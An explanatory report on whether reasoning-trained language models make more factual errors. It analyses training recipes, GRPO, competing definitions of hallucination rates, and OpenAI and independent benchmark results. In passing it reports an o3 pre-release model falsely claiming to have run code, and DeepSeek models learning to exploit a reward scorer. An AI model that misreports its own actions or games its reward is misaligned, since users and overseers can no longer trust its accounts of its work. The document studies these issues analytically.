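# Why reasoning models may make more factual errors, and what synthetic training data does as human-written text runs short

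## What reasoning models, hallucinations and synthetic data are

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Both kinds sometimes present falsehoods as fact, and researchers call these hallucinations. Hallucinations had been getting rarer for two years, but in the spring of 2025 some new reasoning models hallucinated more than the models they replaced.

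Metz and Weise's *A.I. Hallucinations Are Getting Worse* (2025), a New York Times article of that May, offered an explanation that tied the errors to a shortage of human-written text. The argument, as it runs in The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse*, a reprint of the article, comes apart into five links:

1. The newest reasoning systems from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek make more errors than earlier systems did.
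2. Their mathematics improved while their hold on facts got shakier.
3. The companies had used up nearly all the English text on the internet.
4. That pushed them to lean on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.
5. Reinforcement learning works for mathematics and programming but falls short in other areas, and facts paid the price.

The article is more cautious than the list suggests. It says the cause is not entirely clear, and for the fifth link it relies on Laura Perez-Beltrachini of the University of Edinburgh, who said that systems trained this way "start focusing on one task – and start forgetting about others". It also suggests a separate mechanism, in which a model that works step by step can make an error at any step and the errors can compound. That would apply to any long chain of thought, even if text were not running short. Some of the links could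 also be wrong while others are right. Text could be running short without having caused the turn to reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning could damage factual recall even if text were unlimited.

OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila replied, "Hallucinations are not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models." She disputed the generalisation but granted that the rates for two new models, o3 and o4-mini, were higher (on one OpenAI test, o3's was twice that of its predecessor, o1), and said the company was working to lower them. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), published with the models, had already suggested another reading, that o3 makes more claims overall and so gets more of them right and more of them wrong. A dissenter in Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) made a similar argument, that such models guess over and over and will miss more often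 because they take "more swings at the plate".

Lost knowledge should reduce correct answers as wrong ones increase, while a greater readiness to answer should increase both. Even a clear fall in knowledge would not show that the reasoning training caused it, since two models from one company usually differ in many other ways. According to Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, showing this would require one specified change that makes reasoning better and factual reliability worse, with everything else held fixed. They reviewed 58 sources and found no comparison that establishes this, so the trade-off remains possible but unproved.

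### How developers make a reasoning model

Training a model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. (A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word.) The model learns most of what it can later recall about the world during this stage. Pretraining also takes most of the training time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data and code are all public. The larger reasoning model took about 56 days to train on up to 1,024 graphics processors, and 47 of those days were spent on pretraining and two shorter stages that extend it.

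Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer collects example answers, and the model learns to imitate them token by token. For a reasoning model, the examples contain long chains of thought, so the model learns to work through a problem before answering. Reinforcement learning follows. The model produces its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A score that depends only on whether the final answer is correct is called an outcome reward. Olmo 3 adds a stage between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

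OpenAI has disclosed little about its recipe beyond large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model also figures in the newspaper's claim, has disclosed much more, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls its account the clearest documentation of such a recipe. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens and first tried skipping the fine-tuning and using reinforcement learning alone. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% during training on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students. But its reasoning was hard to read, it mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, and it did less well at writing and open-domain questions.

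R1's training had more stages. The team gathered thousands of R1-Zero's chains of thought, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, had another model tidy them up, and fine-tuned the base model on the result. After a round of reinforcement learning, the team sampled many answers from the improved model and used the correct ones for a second, much larger round of fine-tuning. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes the process as a loop in which each stage produces material for the next.

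DeepSeek's stated reasons for this approach are relevant to the fourth link. Guo and colleagues say that human-written demonstrations of reasoning are costly to scale up, and that a model which copies people can get no better than the people it copies. They do not mention a shortage of web text. OpenAI and Google may have different motives, but DeepSeek's example shows that a developer could have reasons to want reinforcement learning even with plenty of text left.

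Their stage-by-stage results are also more mixed than the newspaper's story. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the model answered 17.8% of all questions correctly after the first small round of fine-tuning and 28.2% after the reinforcement learning that followed. This accuracy fell to 24.9% after the second round of fine-tuning, which included general material as well as reasoning, and the final model reached 30.1%. In this run, accuracy fell with fine-tuning and rose with reinforcement learning, but these figures don't show how many of the remaining questions got a false answer and how many an "I don't know".

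### How reinforcement learning turns right and wrong into training

DeepSeek's method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model answers the same question several times (16, in R1's case). A checker gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The method then works out how far each answer stands above or below its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

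Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. A cap on each adjustment and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model keep any single step from changing the model too much.

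If all 16 answers are right, or all wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong scores the size of the update scales exactly with the group's standard deviation, so the model learns most from an evenly split group. Using recorded success rates on about 215,000 mathematics problems, they calculate that the model would learn nothing from 44% of groups of eight answers. A variant called DAPO discards these groups. Another, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing by it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions.

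The score doesn't measure whether the facts in a model's working are true. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage, so an invented date in the working of a correct solution becomes more likely along with everything else. Under a plain 1-or-0 score, "I don't know" gets the same 0 as a confident falsehood. The working also may not be what produced the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports tasks on which the chain of thought ended up having little effect on the answer. On those tasks, training a model to answer without any reasoning improved accuracy by a similar amount.

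An outcome reward is also limited to what its checker can assess. R1's reinforcement learning used about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 on coding, 22,000 on science and 15,000 on logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to check automatically whether a proof is correct. The science questions test knowledge, but they are multiple choice, with no option to decline. Open factual questions are in a separate pool of 66,000 general prompts, which also includes creative writing and role-play. A second model scores those answers for helpfulness, without checking them against a list of facts. DeepSeek used this scoring only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because it found that with longer exposure the model learned to exploit the scorer.

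### What counts as a hallucination

Yu and colleagues distinguish factuality, which is whether a statement is true of the world, from source faithfulness, which is whether a document the model was given supports it. A statement can easily have one without the other. If a user asks for a summary of a contract and the model adds a true fact about the company that the contract never mentions, the summary is factual but unfaithful to the contract.

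*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different definition, which reserves "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the model's training data or the user's prompt. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might say that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. By late 2024 that answer is wrong, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it matches the training data. If a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where the document says they took place, "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the Games really were in Paris.

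This distinction is useful because the remedies differ: a model with stale knowledge needs newer information, and a model that invents things needs to learn when to stop. But outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, so they can't tell which fault they are looking at. The tests in the newspaper's account don't try to separate the two. OpenAI's two tests check a model's answers to questions about the world against known facts. A third, by the company Vectara, checks summaries of news articles for claims the articles don't support. In ordinary use, "hallucination" covers failures on either kind of test, but a model that gets worse at summarising has not necessarily forgotten anything.

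### Three rates from the same answers

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain (decline to answer). A hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by a denominator that testers disagree about.

Take an invented model A that faces 100 questions. It gets 50 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 20. As a share of all questions, its hallucination rate is 30%. As a share of the 80 questions it attempted, the rate is 37.5%. As a share of the 50 it did not answer correctly, it is 60%. Nothing about the model has changed between those sentences. A second invented model, B, also gives 30 wrong answers, but it knows less and abstains more:

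| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong | 30 | 30 |
| Abstained | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions | 37.5% | 50% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 43% |

The models tie on one measure, A does better on another and B does better on the last. All three measures are useful. The share of all questions that get false answers shows how often a user will encounter a falsehood. The share of attempted questions shows how far to trust an answer the model gives. The share of questions not answered correctly shows how often, when the model fails to produce the right answer, it gives a false one instead of declining to answer.

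All three are in use. OpenAI's card for o3 does not give its formula, but the accuracy and hallucination rate it lists for o1 on questions about people add up to 0.63, which is consistent with dividing by all questions, with abstentions making up the rest. Bang and colleagues divide by attempted questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, divides by everything not fully correct, including partly correct answers. On that test, OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The second figure is 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49 of every hundred questions, so it does not mean that four in five answers were false.

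Abstention can change these figures greatly in real models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, tested two small models of the time. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku abstained on 75% of the questions, got 19.6% wrong and got 5.1% right. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini abstained on fewer than 1%, got 90.5% wrong and got 8.6% right. Counting only attempted questions, the error rates are much closer, at 79% for Haiku and 91% for GPT-4o mini, so the models differed mainly in how often they abstained.

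SimpleQA counts an answer as wrong if any part of it contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge. For example, if a question asks who scored a goal, an answer that names the right player but adds that a teammate may have scored too is counted as wrong.

### What developers use synthetic data for

Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote or rewrote. The term covers practices with different risks, and people often apply an argument about one practice to another.

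Developers can pretrain models on model-written text, alongside or instead of human text. A shortage of human text would most directly encourage this use of synthetic data. Olmo 3, for example, was deliberately trained on model-written chains of thought, mixed into a 100-billion-token stage at the end of pretraining. Model-written text can also get into pretraining data by accident. Guo and colleagues say they pretrained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text added, but found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Anyone who gathers text from the web now collects some model-written text.

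In fine-tuning, synthetic data consists of answers and chains of thought that one model writes and another model, or a later version of the same one, learns to imitate. Nearly all the data in R1's second round of fine-tuning was of this kind. It included about 600,000 reasoning examples that the model had produced itself and about 200,000 others on tasks such as writing and factual questions, many of them reused from an earlier DeepSeek model. Training a model on a different model's output is called distillation. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, point out that the small "R1-Distill" models learned their long chains of thought this way, from R1's output, so their errors can't simply be attributed to reinforcement learning. Producing such text takes a lot of computing. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the generation of synthetic data for Olmo 3's later stages at about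 4.9 million processor-hours. The larger model's entire 56-day training run took roughly 1.4 million, though on different chips, so the hours aren't directly comparable.

A model's attempts during reinforcement learning are also text that it wrote and then learned from, though people seldom call them synthetic data. R1-Zero trained on 512 of its own answers at each of 10,400 steps, over five million in all. Because these attempts are scored, the model also learns to move away from the ones that failed, whereas in fine-tuning it imitates whatever it is shown, including mistakes.

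The newspaper's two themes are one subject here, because a developer who turns to reinforcement learning as human text runs out is replacing text written by people with text written by the model and checked by a program. People still have to supply questions with answers that a program can verify, but DeepSeek needed only tens of thousands of those in mathematics. The checker protects well against wrong final answers, but much less against a false statement halfway through a chain of thought that ends correctly. When the developer uses that chain in the next round of fine-tuning, the model is trained to imitate the false statement too.

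## What the developers' own tests show

The figures behind the 2025 headlines came from OpenAI itself. That April, it released o3, its new flagship reasoning model, and the smaller o4-mini. Its safety report on the two models, as later expanded, gives scores on two sets of factual questions. SimpleQA has about four thousand questions with short answers, and PersonQA covers publicly available facts about people. OpenAI picked both tests because they tend to cause hallucinations, so the scores don't estimate how often an ordinary ChatGPT user would be told something false.

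### The figures for o1, o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI set the two new models beside o1, the reasoning model that came before o3:

| Test | Measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| PersonQA | Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA | Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |

On PersonQA, o3's hallucination rate was twice o1's, but its accuracy also rose by 12 points. The higher accuracy fits OpenAI's explanation that o3 makes more claims, and is harder to square with the idea that o3 lost knowledge. OpenAI added that the effect looked minor on SimpleQA and larger on PersonQA, and that finding the cause would take more research.

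The table contains enough to check that explanation. If both rates are shares of all questions, as their sums suggest, then every 100 PersonQA questions break down like this:

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| Wrong | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| Not answered | 37 | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 30% | 80% | 75% |

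So o1 left about 37 questions in 100 unanswered, and o3 only about 8. With those 29 extra answers, o3 got about 12 more questions right and 17 more wrong. The size of the increase in hallucinations depends on which questions are counted. From o1 to o3, the rate doubled as a share of all questions, rose by about two-fifths as a share of attempted questions, and nearly tripled as a share of questions the model didn't get right.

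Only about 41% of the extra answers were right, compared with 75% of the answers o1 gave. This is what one would expect if o1 had abstained mostly on the questions it was most likely to get wrong. Similarly, if a student who skips a third of an exam and gets three-quarters of the rest right is told to attempt nearly every question, she will, with the same knowledge, gain some marks and make many more mistakes.

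This arithmetic can't establish whether o3 has more or less factual knowledge than o1. If o1 had answered the questions it skipped, it might have got a dozen of them right. The totals can also hide losses, because o3 could have lost some facts that o1 had and made up the difference with others. Only question-by-question results would reveal such losses.

On SimpleQA, o1 left about 9 in 100 questions unanswered, and o3 left none after rounding. Per 100 questions, o3 gave about 2 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones, which raised the error rate on attempted questions from 48% to 51%. The effect may have been small on this test because o1 already answered almost everything.

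This analysis assumes that OpenAI calculated both rates as shares of all questions. The company describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers", but if both rates were shares of attempted questions, each model's two figures would add up to 100%, and o1's fall well short. It is harder to rule out that accuracy is a share of attempted questions and hallucinations are a share of all questions. In that case, o1 would have attempted only about 30 questions in 100 and o3 about 80, and errors per attempted question would have fallen from 53% for o1 to 41% for o3. It is more likely that both rates are shares of all questions, because OpenAI later used "accuracy" that way when it published a full breakdown of o4-mini's SimpleQA answers. Under either interpretation, o3 attempted far more questions than o1.

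The figures for o4-mini look more like missing knowledge, since it gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones than o1 on both tests. OpenAI had expected this, reasoning that smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. The table includes the larger o1 but not o3-mini, the earlier small model, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's small models were getting worse.

A more basic problem with using this table against reasoning models is that OpenAI trained all three models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. The introduction of that training therefore can't explain why o3 answered more questions than o1. The cause might have been more of the same training or something else, such as o3's ability to search the web and run code partway through its chain of thought.

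### GPT-5 and its predecessors

OpenAI's next generation went the other way. OpenAI lists GPT-5-thinking as the successor to o3, and GPT-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) breaks down the two small models' answers on SimpleQA:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

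For every 100 questions, the newer model answered 51 fewer than o4-mini, giving 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. OpenAI uses the comparison to argue that scoring models on accuracy alone rewards guessing, because o4-mini scores slightly higher on that measure.

GPT-5-thinking-mini, also a reasoning model, has a hallucination rate (the share of all questions it answers wrongly) about two-thirds lower than o4-mini's, with almost the same accuracy. It doesn't appear to know more than o4-mini, but it declines to answer more often. When it does answer, it is still wrong 54% of the time, compared with 76% for o4-mini. The hallucination rate is a poor measure of how much a model has forgotten, because it can change this much while accuracy barely changes.

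The o4-mini scores also differ by four points from those OpenAI published in April, which were 20% right and 79% wrong. Chance is unlikely to move a score that far on four thousand questions, so the model or the test had probably changed. That makes o3's two-point lead over o1 in SimpleQA accuracy too small to rely on.

A separate test brought in models that weren't trained to reason. OpenAI measured factual errors on real ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing switched on, by counting the individual claims in each response:

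| | Type | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Non-reasoning | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-main | Non-reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5-thinking | Reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

o3's individual claims were about as reliable as GPT-4o's, but it made more claims per response, and slightly more of its responses contained a major error. OpenAI had described the same pattern on PersonQA, where the effect was larger.

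In the GPT-5 generation, the reasoning model made more correct claims per response than GPT-5-main, and its share of incorrect claims was less than half as large. A model can therefore make more claims without making more false ones.

Because the models could browse, these figures can't settle whether reasoning training damages a model's recall of facts. A model that can look things up relies less on recall, and a reasoning model may search more often or read the results more carefully. GPT-5-thinking could in principle have worse recall than GPT-5-main and still do better on this test. That wouldn't matter much to someone using ChatGPT with browsing on.

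### The GPT-6 series

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) introduces three tiers of models, with Sol as the flagship, Terra as a cheaper option and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. GPT-6 Astra followed in September as a new top model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a hallucination test built from anonymised ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. Its hallucination results for Astra don't include SimpleQA or PersonQA. OpenAI counted how often a model made any error and how often it repeated the one the user had flagged. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both counts, and the gap was widest at the settings that allow the least reasoning. OpenAI gives the rates only in a chart and warns that they are much higher than in everyday use because the test concentrates on hard cases.

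The way OpenAI chose those cases also favours new models, because the test uses conversations in which earlier models failed. Even a new model that was no more reliable overall would probably do better on them, since some of its failures would occur in other conversations. Similarly, OpenAI says in the card that older models do worse on its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, because the prompts were written to defeat those models. OpenAI doesn't say which models the flagged conversations came from, so there is no way to tell how much of Astra's lead comes from the selection.

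OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal benchmark. It gives no figures for Anthropic's or Google's models on that benchmark. Astra also solved 97.6% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mathematics and factual reliability therefore both improved between these two models, whereas the newspaper described one improving as the other got worse.

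Both hallucination rates are each model's best result at any reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computing a model spends on its chain of thought. This setting can change error rates substantially. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's results for GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-priced model released in October 2026, on an internal set of prompts that tend to induce errors. At low effort, the error rate was 16.7% for the new model and 53.6% for the older GPT-5.6 Terra. At maximum effort, the new model's rate was 4.3%, 18 points below the older model's rate of about 22%.

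Mynavi News' *OpenAI、日常業務向け「GPT-6.1 Terra」発表 視覚推論やPC操作を改善* (2026), a Japanese report on the same release, adds that 4.3% is about the same as GPT-6 Astra's figure. OpenAI's announcement gives Astra 4.2%, so the two figures probably come from the same benchmark. The prompts are deliberately difficult, so 53.6% doesn't mean GPT-5.6 Terra got half of its everyday answers wrong.

At maximum reasoning effort, the error rate fell by more than half for the older version of Terra and by about three-quarters for the newer one. If each extra reasoning step simply added more mistakes, the rates should have risen. But a model working at maximum effort may also search the web more or decline to answer more often, and neither outlet reports whether search was on or how OpenAI counted abstentions.

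Error rates haven't fallen with every release. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the updated model made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI showed those error rates only in a chart. On OpenAI's test of health questions, the average answer shrank from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100.

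The model got measurably worse at facts in only three weeks, and the stated aims of the update were about style. OpenAI's explanation for o3 doesn't obviously fit this case, because shorter answers should leave less room for false claims. The cause is unclear, but the episode suggests that not every rise in errors comes from too much mathematics training or too little human text.

A claim about GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, depends even more on the tools and instructions added to the model. Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a version for lawyers made 95% fewer material hallucinations per assignment than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of 120 legal tasks. That version has its own legal search index and special instructions for legal reasoning. The result may matter a lot to a law firm, but it doesn't separate what the model knows from what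 it can look up.

### What outsiders can't check

All of these results come from OpenAI, so they don't cover Google or DeepSeek, whose systems the newspaper also named. Outsiders also can't rerun most of the tests. SimpleQA is public, but when the o3 results came out, OpenAI had released only a short description of PersonQA. Without knowing how many questions PersonQA contains, outsiders can't calculate a margin of error for the best-known comparison. OpenAI's card originally included only the PersonQA scores. The company later added the SimpleQA scores, on which o3 and o1 are much closer.

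OpenAI also decides which results to publish. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025) reported that when the company opened a public page of safety results in May 2025, it described them as "a subset" of its evaluations. That doesn't mean it hid bad results, and it did publish the embarrassing o3 figures.

OpenAI's tests have changed too much to show a single trend from o1 to GPT-6. The company first tested models on short factual questions, then checked claims in live traffic, and later used conversations that users had flagged. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's card for an October update, lists the flagged conversations as its only hallucination test. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that safety scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its graders, data and policies change over time.

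Even within one generation of models, error rates can vary with the reasoning setting. GPT-6.1 Terra makes one error in six prompts at low effort and one in twenty-three at maximum effort. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use the models that way, and ran its capability tests at the highest. The Astra announcement instead gives the best hallucination score achieved at any setting.

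The software around a model can matter just as much. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that when the ARC Prize Foundation ran GPT-6 Astra on its test of abstract reasoning, the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's software and 99.9% with OpenAI's. The test measured reasoning rather than factual accuracy, but a hallucination score can similarly depend on which tools a model has.

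The most important thing missing from these reports is a comparison of the same pretrained model with and without reasoning training, using the same questions and tools. GPT-5-main and GPT-5-thinking come closest, but OpenAI lists them as successors to two different models, GPT-4o and o3, and they may differ in much more than their reasoning training. Testing a single model at different effort settings can't replace this comparison, because the setting changes how long the model reasons but not how it was trained. Any damage that reasoning training did to the model's memory would be present even at the lowest setting.

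## What independent tests show

Outside testers can give models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and others the same task and grade the answers the same way, but they can't retrain a company's model without its reasoning stage.

### Vectara's summary test

The newspaper's figures for DeepSeek came from Vectara, a company that sells AI software for working with business documents and runs a public leaderboard of hallucination rates. Metz and Weise reported that R1 hallucinated 14.3% of the time on Vectara's test and o3 6.8%, while other leading models did so roughly 1% to 4% of the time.

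Vectara gives a model an article to summarise, then passes the summary to a detection model called HHEM, which scores it between 0 and 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. R1's figure is a share of summaries, so about one in seven failed. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also stops outsiders from examining the failures.

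The test measures how faithful a summary is to its source, so a true fact that isn't in the source can still count against it. A model that had lost facts would have fewer to add. R1's high rate could come from often adding background or from making things up, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

Vectara also found that R1 hallucinates more than V3, DeepSeek's non-reasoning model, so R1's result does not only reflect a general weakness in DeepSeek's models. But the 14.3% figure is a poor baseline for judging later models because it comes from the older version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which used short documents. Vectara has since moved to a harder set of articles, on which a model could score worse without being less reliable.

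### False claims about running code

In April 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported that a pre-release version of o3 claimed to have run code when it had no means of doing so. This differs from getting a fact about the world wrong or departing from a document, because the model gave a false account of its own actions.

Transluce offered several hypotheses about the cause. One was that an outcome reward gives a model no reason to admit that it can't do something. Another was that the model loses access to its earlier chain of thought as a conversation goes on, so if a user asks how it got an answer, it may invent a plausible explanation. This second hypothesis doesn't involve mathematics crowding out facts or a shortage of text. Transluce couldn't test either idea directly because it couldn't inspect OpenAI's training. Examples like these also don't show how often ordinary users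 would run into the problem.

### HalluHard

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) set models a much harder task than summarising one article. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model must support its factual claims with citations.

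For law, research and medicine, an automated judge built on GPT-5-mini picks out individual claims, searches for the cited source and reads its full text, including PDFs. A claim fails if the source is wrong, doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. The team checked up to five claims per response, and the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that failed. For coding, the rate is the share of responses that failed, and a single invented package, import or function is enough to fail a response, so the headline average combines per-claim and per-response rates.

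Two postgraduate students also checked more than 120 claims by hand. The judge's verdicts matched theirs 97% of the time on whether the reference was right and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim.

Claude Opus 4.5 had an average rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it, and the second figure was the lowest of the 17 configurations. A true statement fails if the model attaches the wrong paper to it, so the 60.0% is not the share of statements that were false. On research questions without search, Opus gave a bad reference for 38.6% of claims, and the content failed to match the source for 83.9%. Search cut those figures to 7.0% and 29.5%. From memory, models are much better at naming a real paper than at stating what is in it, perhaps because titles appear in many places on the web and the details appear only in the paper.

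Fan and colleagues also ran three models with reasoning switched off and on:

| Average hallucination rate | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8% | 76.8% |

Reasoning helped both OpenAI models and made almost no difference to DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's one-point rise comes entirely from coding, where the rate went from 67.8% to 74.6%. In the other three subjects the reasoning mode did very slightly better.

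These results count against the idea that working step by step makes a model less factual. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of the training, since any damage it did would show up in both columns.

Stronger reasoning also produced longer answers, with more claims and references, and raising the reasoning effort further didn't reliably lower the rate of unsupported claims. Because this rate is per claim, a longer answer can contain more unsupported claims even when the rate stays the same.

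HalluHard gives some support to the newspaper's other suggestion, that errors compound, though across a conversation rather than within a chain of thought. In the three subjects that need citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, apparently because the model treats its own earlier text as reliable. In coding, rates fell in later turns, because those conversations tend to start with a broad request and narrow to a particular bug, which gives the model less opportunity to make things up.

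In a smaller experiment, the team asked models 350 short questions, some about real but obscure things, such as paintings shown in local galleries, and others about things that don't exist. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items than on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training data contains just enough information about an obscure painting to make a guess worthwhile. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning on, while DeepSeek's model showed the opposite trend. If that holds more widely, whether reasoning makes a model less likely to abstain depends on how its developer trained it.

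### AA-Omniscience

The test from Artificial Analysis gives models neither documents nor search. The original version, by Jackson and colleagues, had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, from law and medicine to software. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy ones. For one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the answers. It was chosen because it agreed with human graders more closely than the alternatives did.

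Under the test's instructions, each model should answer only if it is confident, and abstaining is better than being wrong. Guessing therefore violates the instructions, which isn't necessarily true in an ordinary quiz.

The hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by all questions not answered correctly, gives odd results at the extremes. A model that gets 95 questions in 100 right and the other 5 wrong has a rate of 100%, because it gave a false answer every time it lacked the right one, while a model that gets 5 right and abstains on the other 95 has a rate of 0%. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model without reasoning that would be a poor choice as a source of facts.

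Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. This penalises guessing without rewarding ignorance as much, though a model that declines to answer can still rank high when other models do poorly. In the first results, from November 2025, a model that answered no questions would have scored zero and ranked fourth out of 36.

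Those results gave some support to the previous spring's worries. General ability was a poor guide to factual reliability. For example, Llama 3.1 405B, an older and very large model without reasoning training, had a better net score than newer and generally more capable systems such as Kimi K2 Thinking.

Later models changed the picture. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* gives figures for OpenAI's flagship of spring 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* gives them for two models from that autumn. Converting the published percentages into answers per 100 questions makes them easier to compare:

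| | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Published hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 51 | 7 | 42 | 15% |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the published rate rose by five points while the number of wrong answers fell by a quarter. GPT-5.5 knew more, so fewer questions were left for it to get wrong, but it guessed on nearly all of those. A headline about the rate would have had the model getting worse, and a user asking these questions would have met fewer falsehoods. With Astra both measures improved. (Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* gives Astra's rate as 54%, which would mean 20 wrong answers rather than 19.)

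Argon and Astra have almost the same net score, about 44, but Astra gets 12 more questions right and 12 more wrong than Argon. Which is better depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Someone who will check every answer anyway may prefer Astra, while someone who can't check may well prefer Argon.

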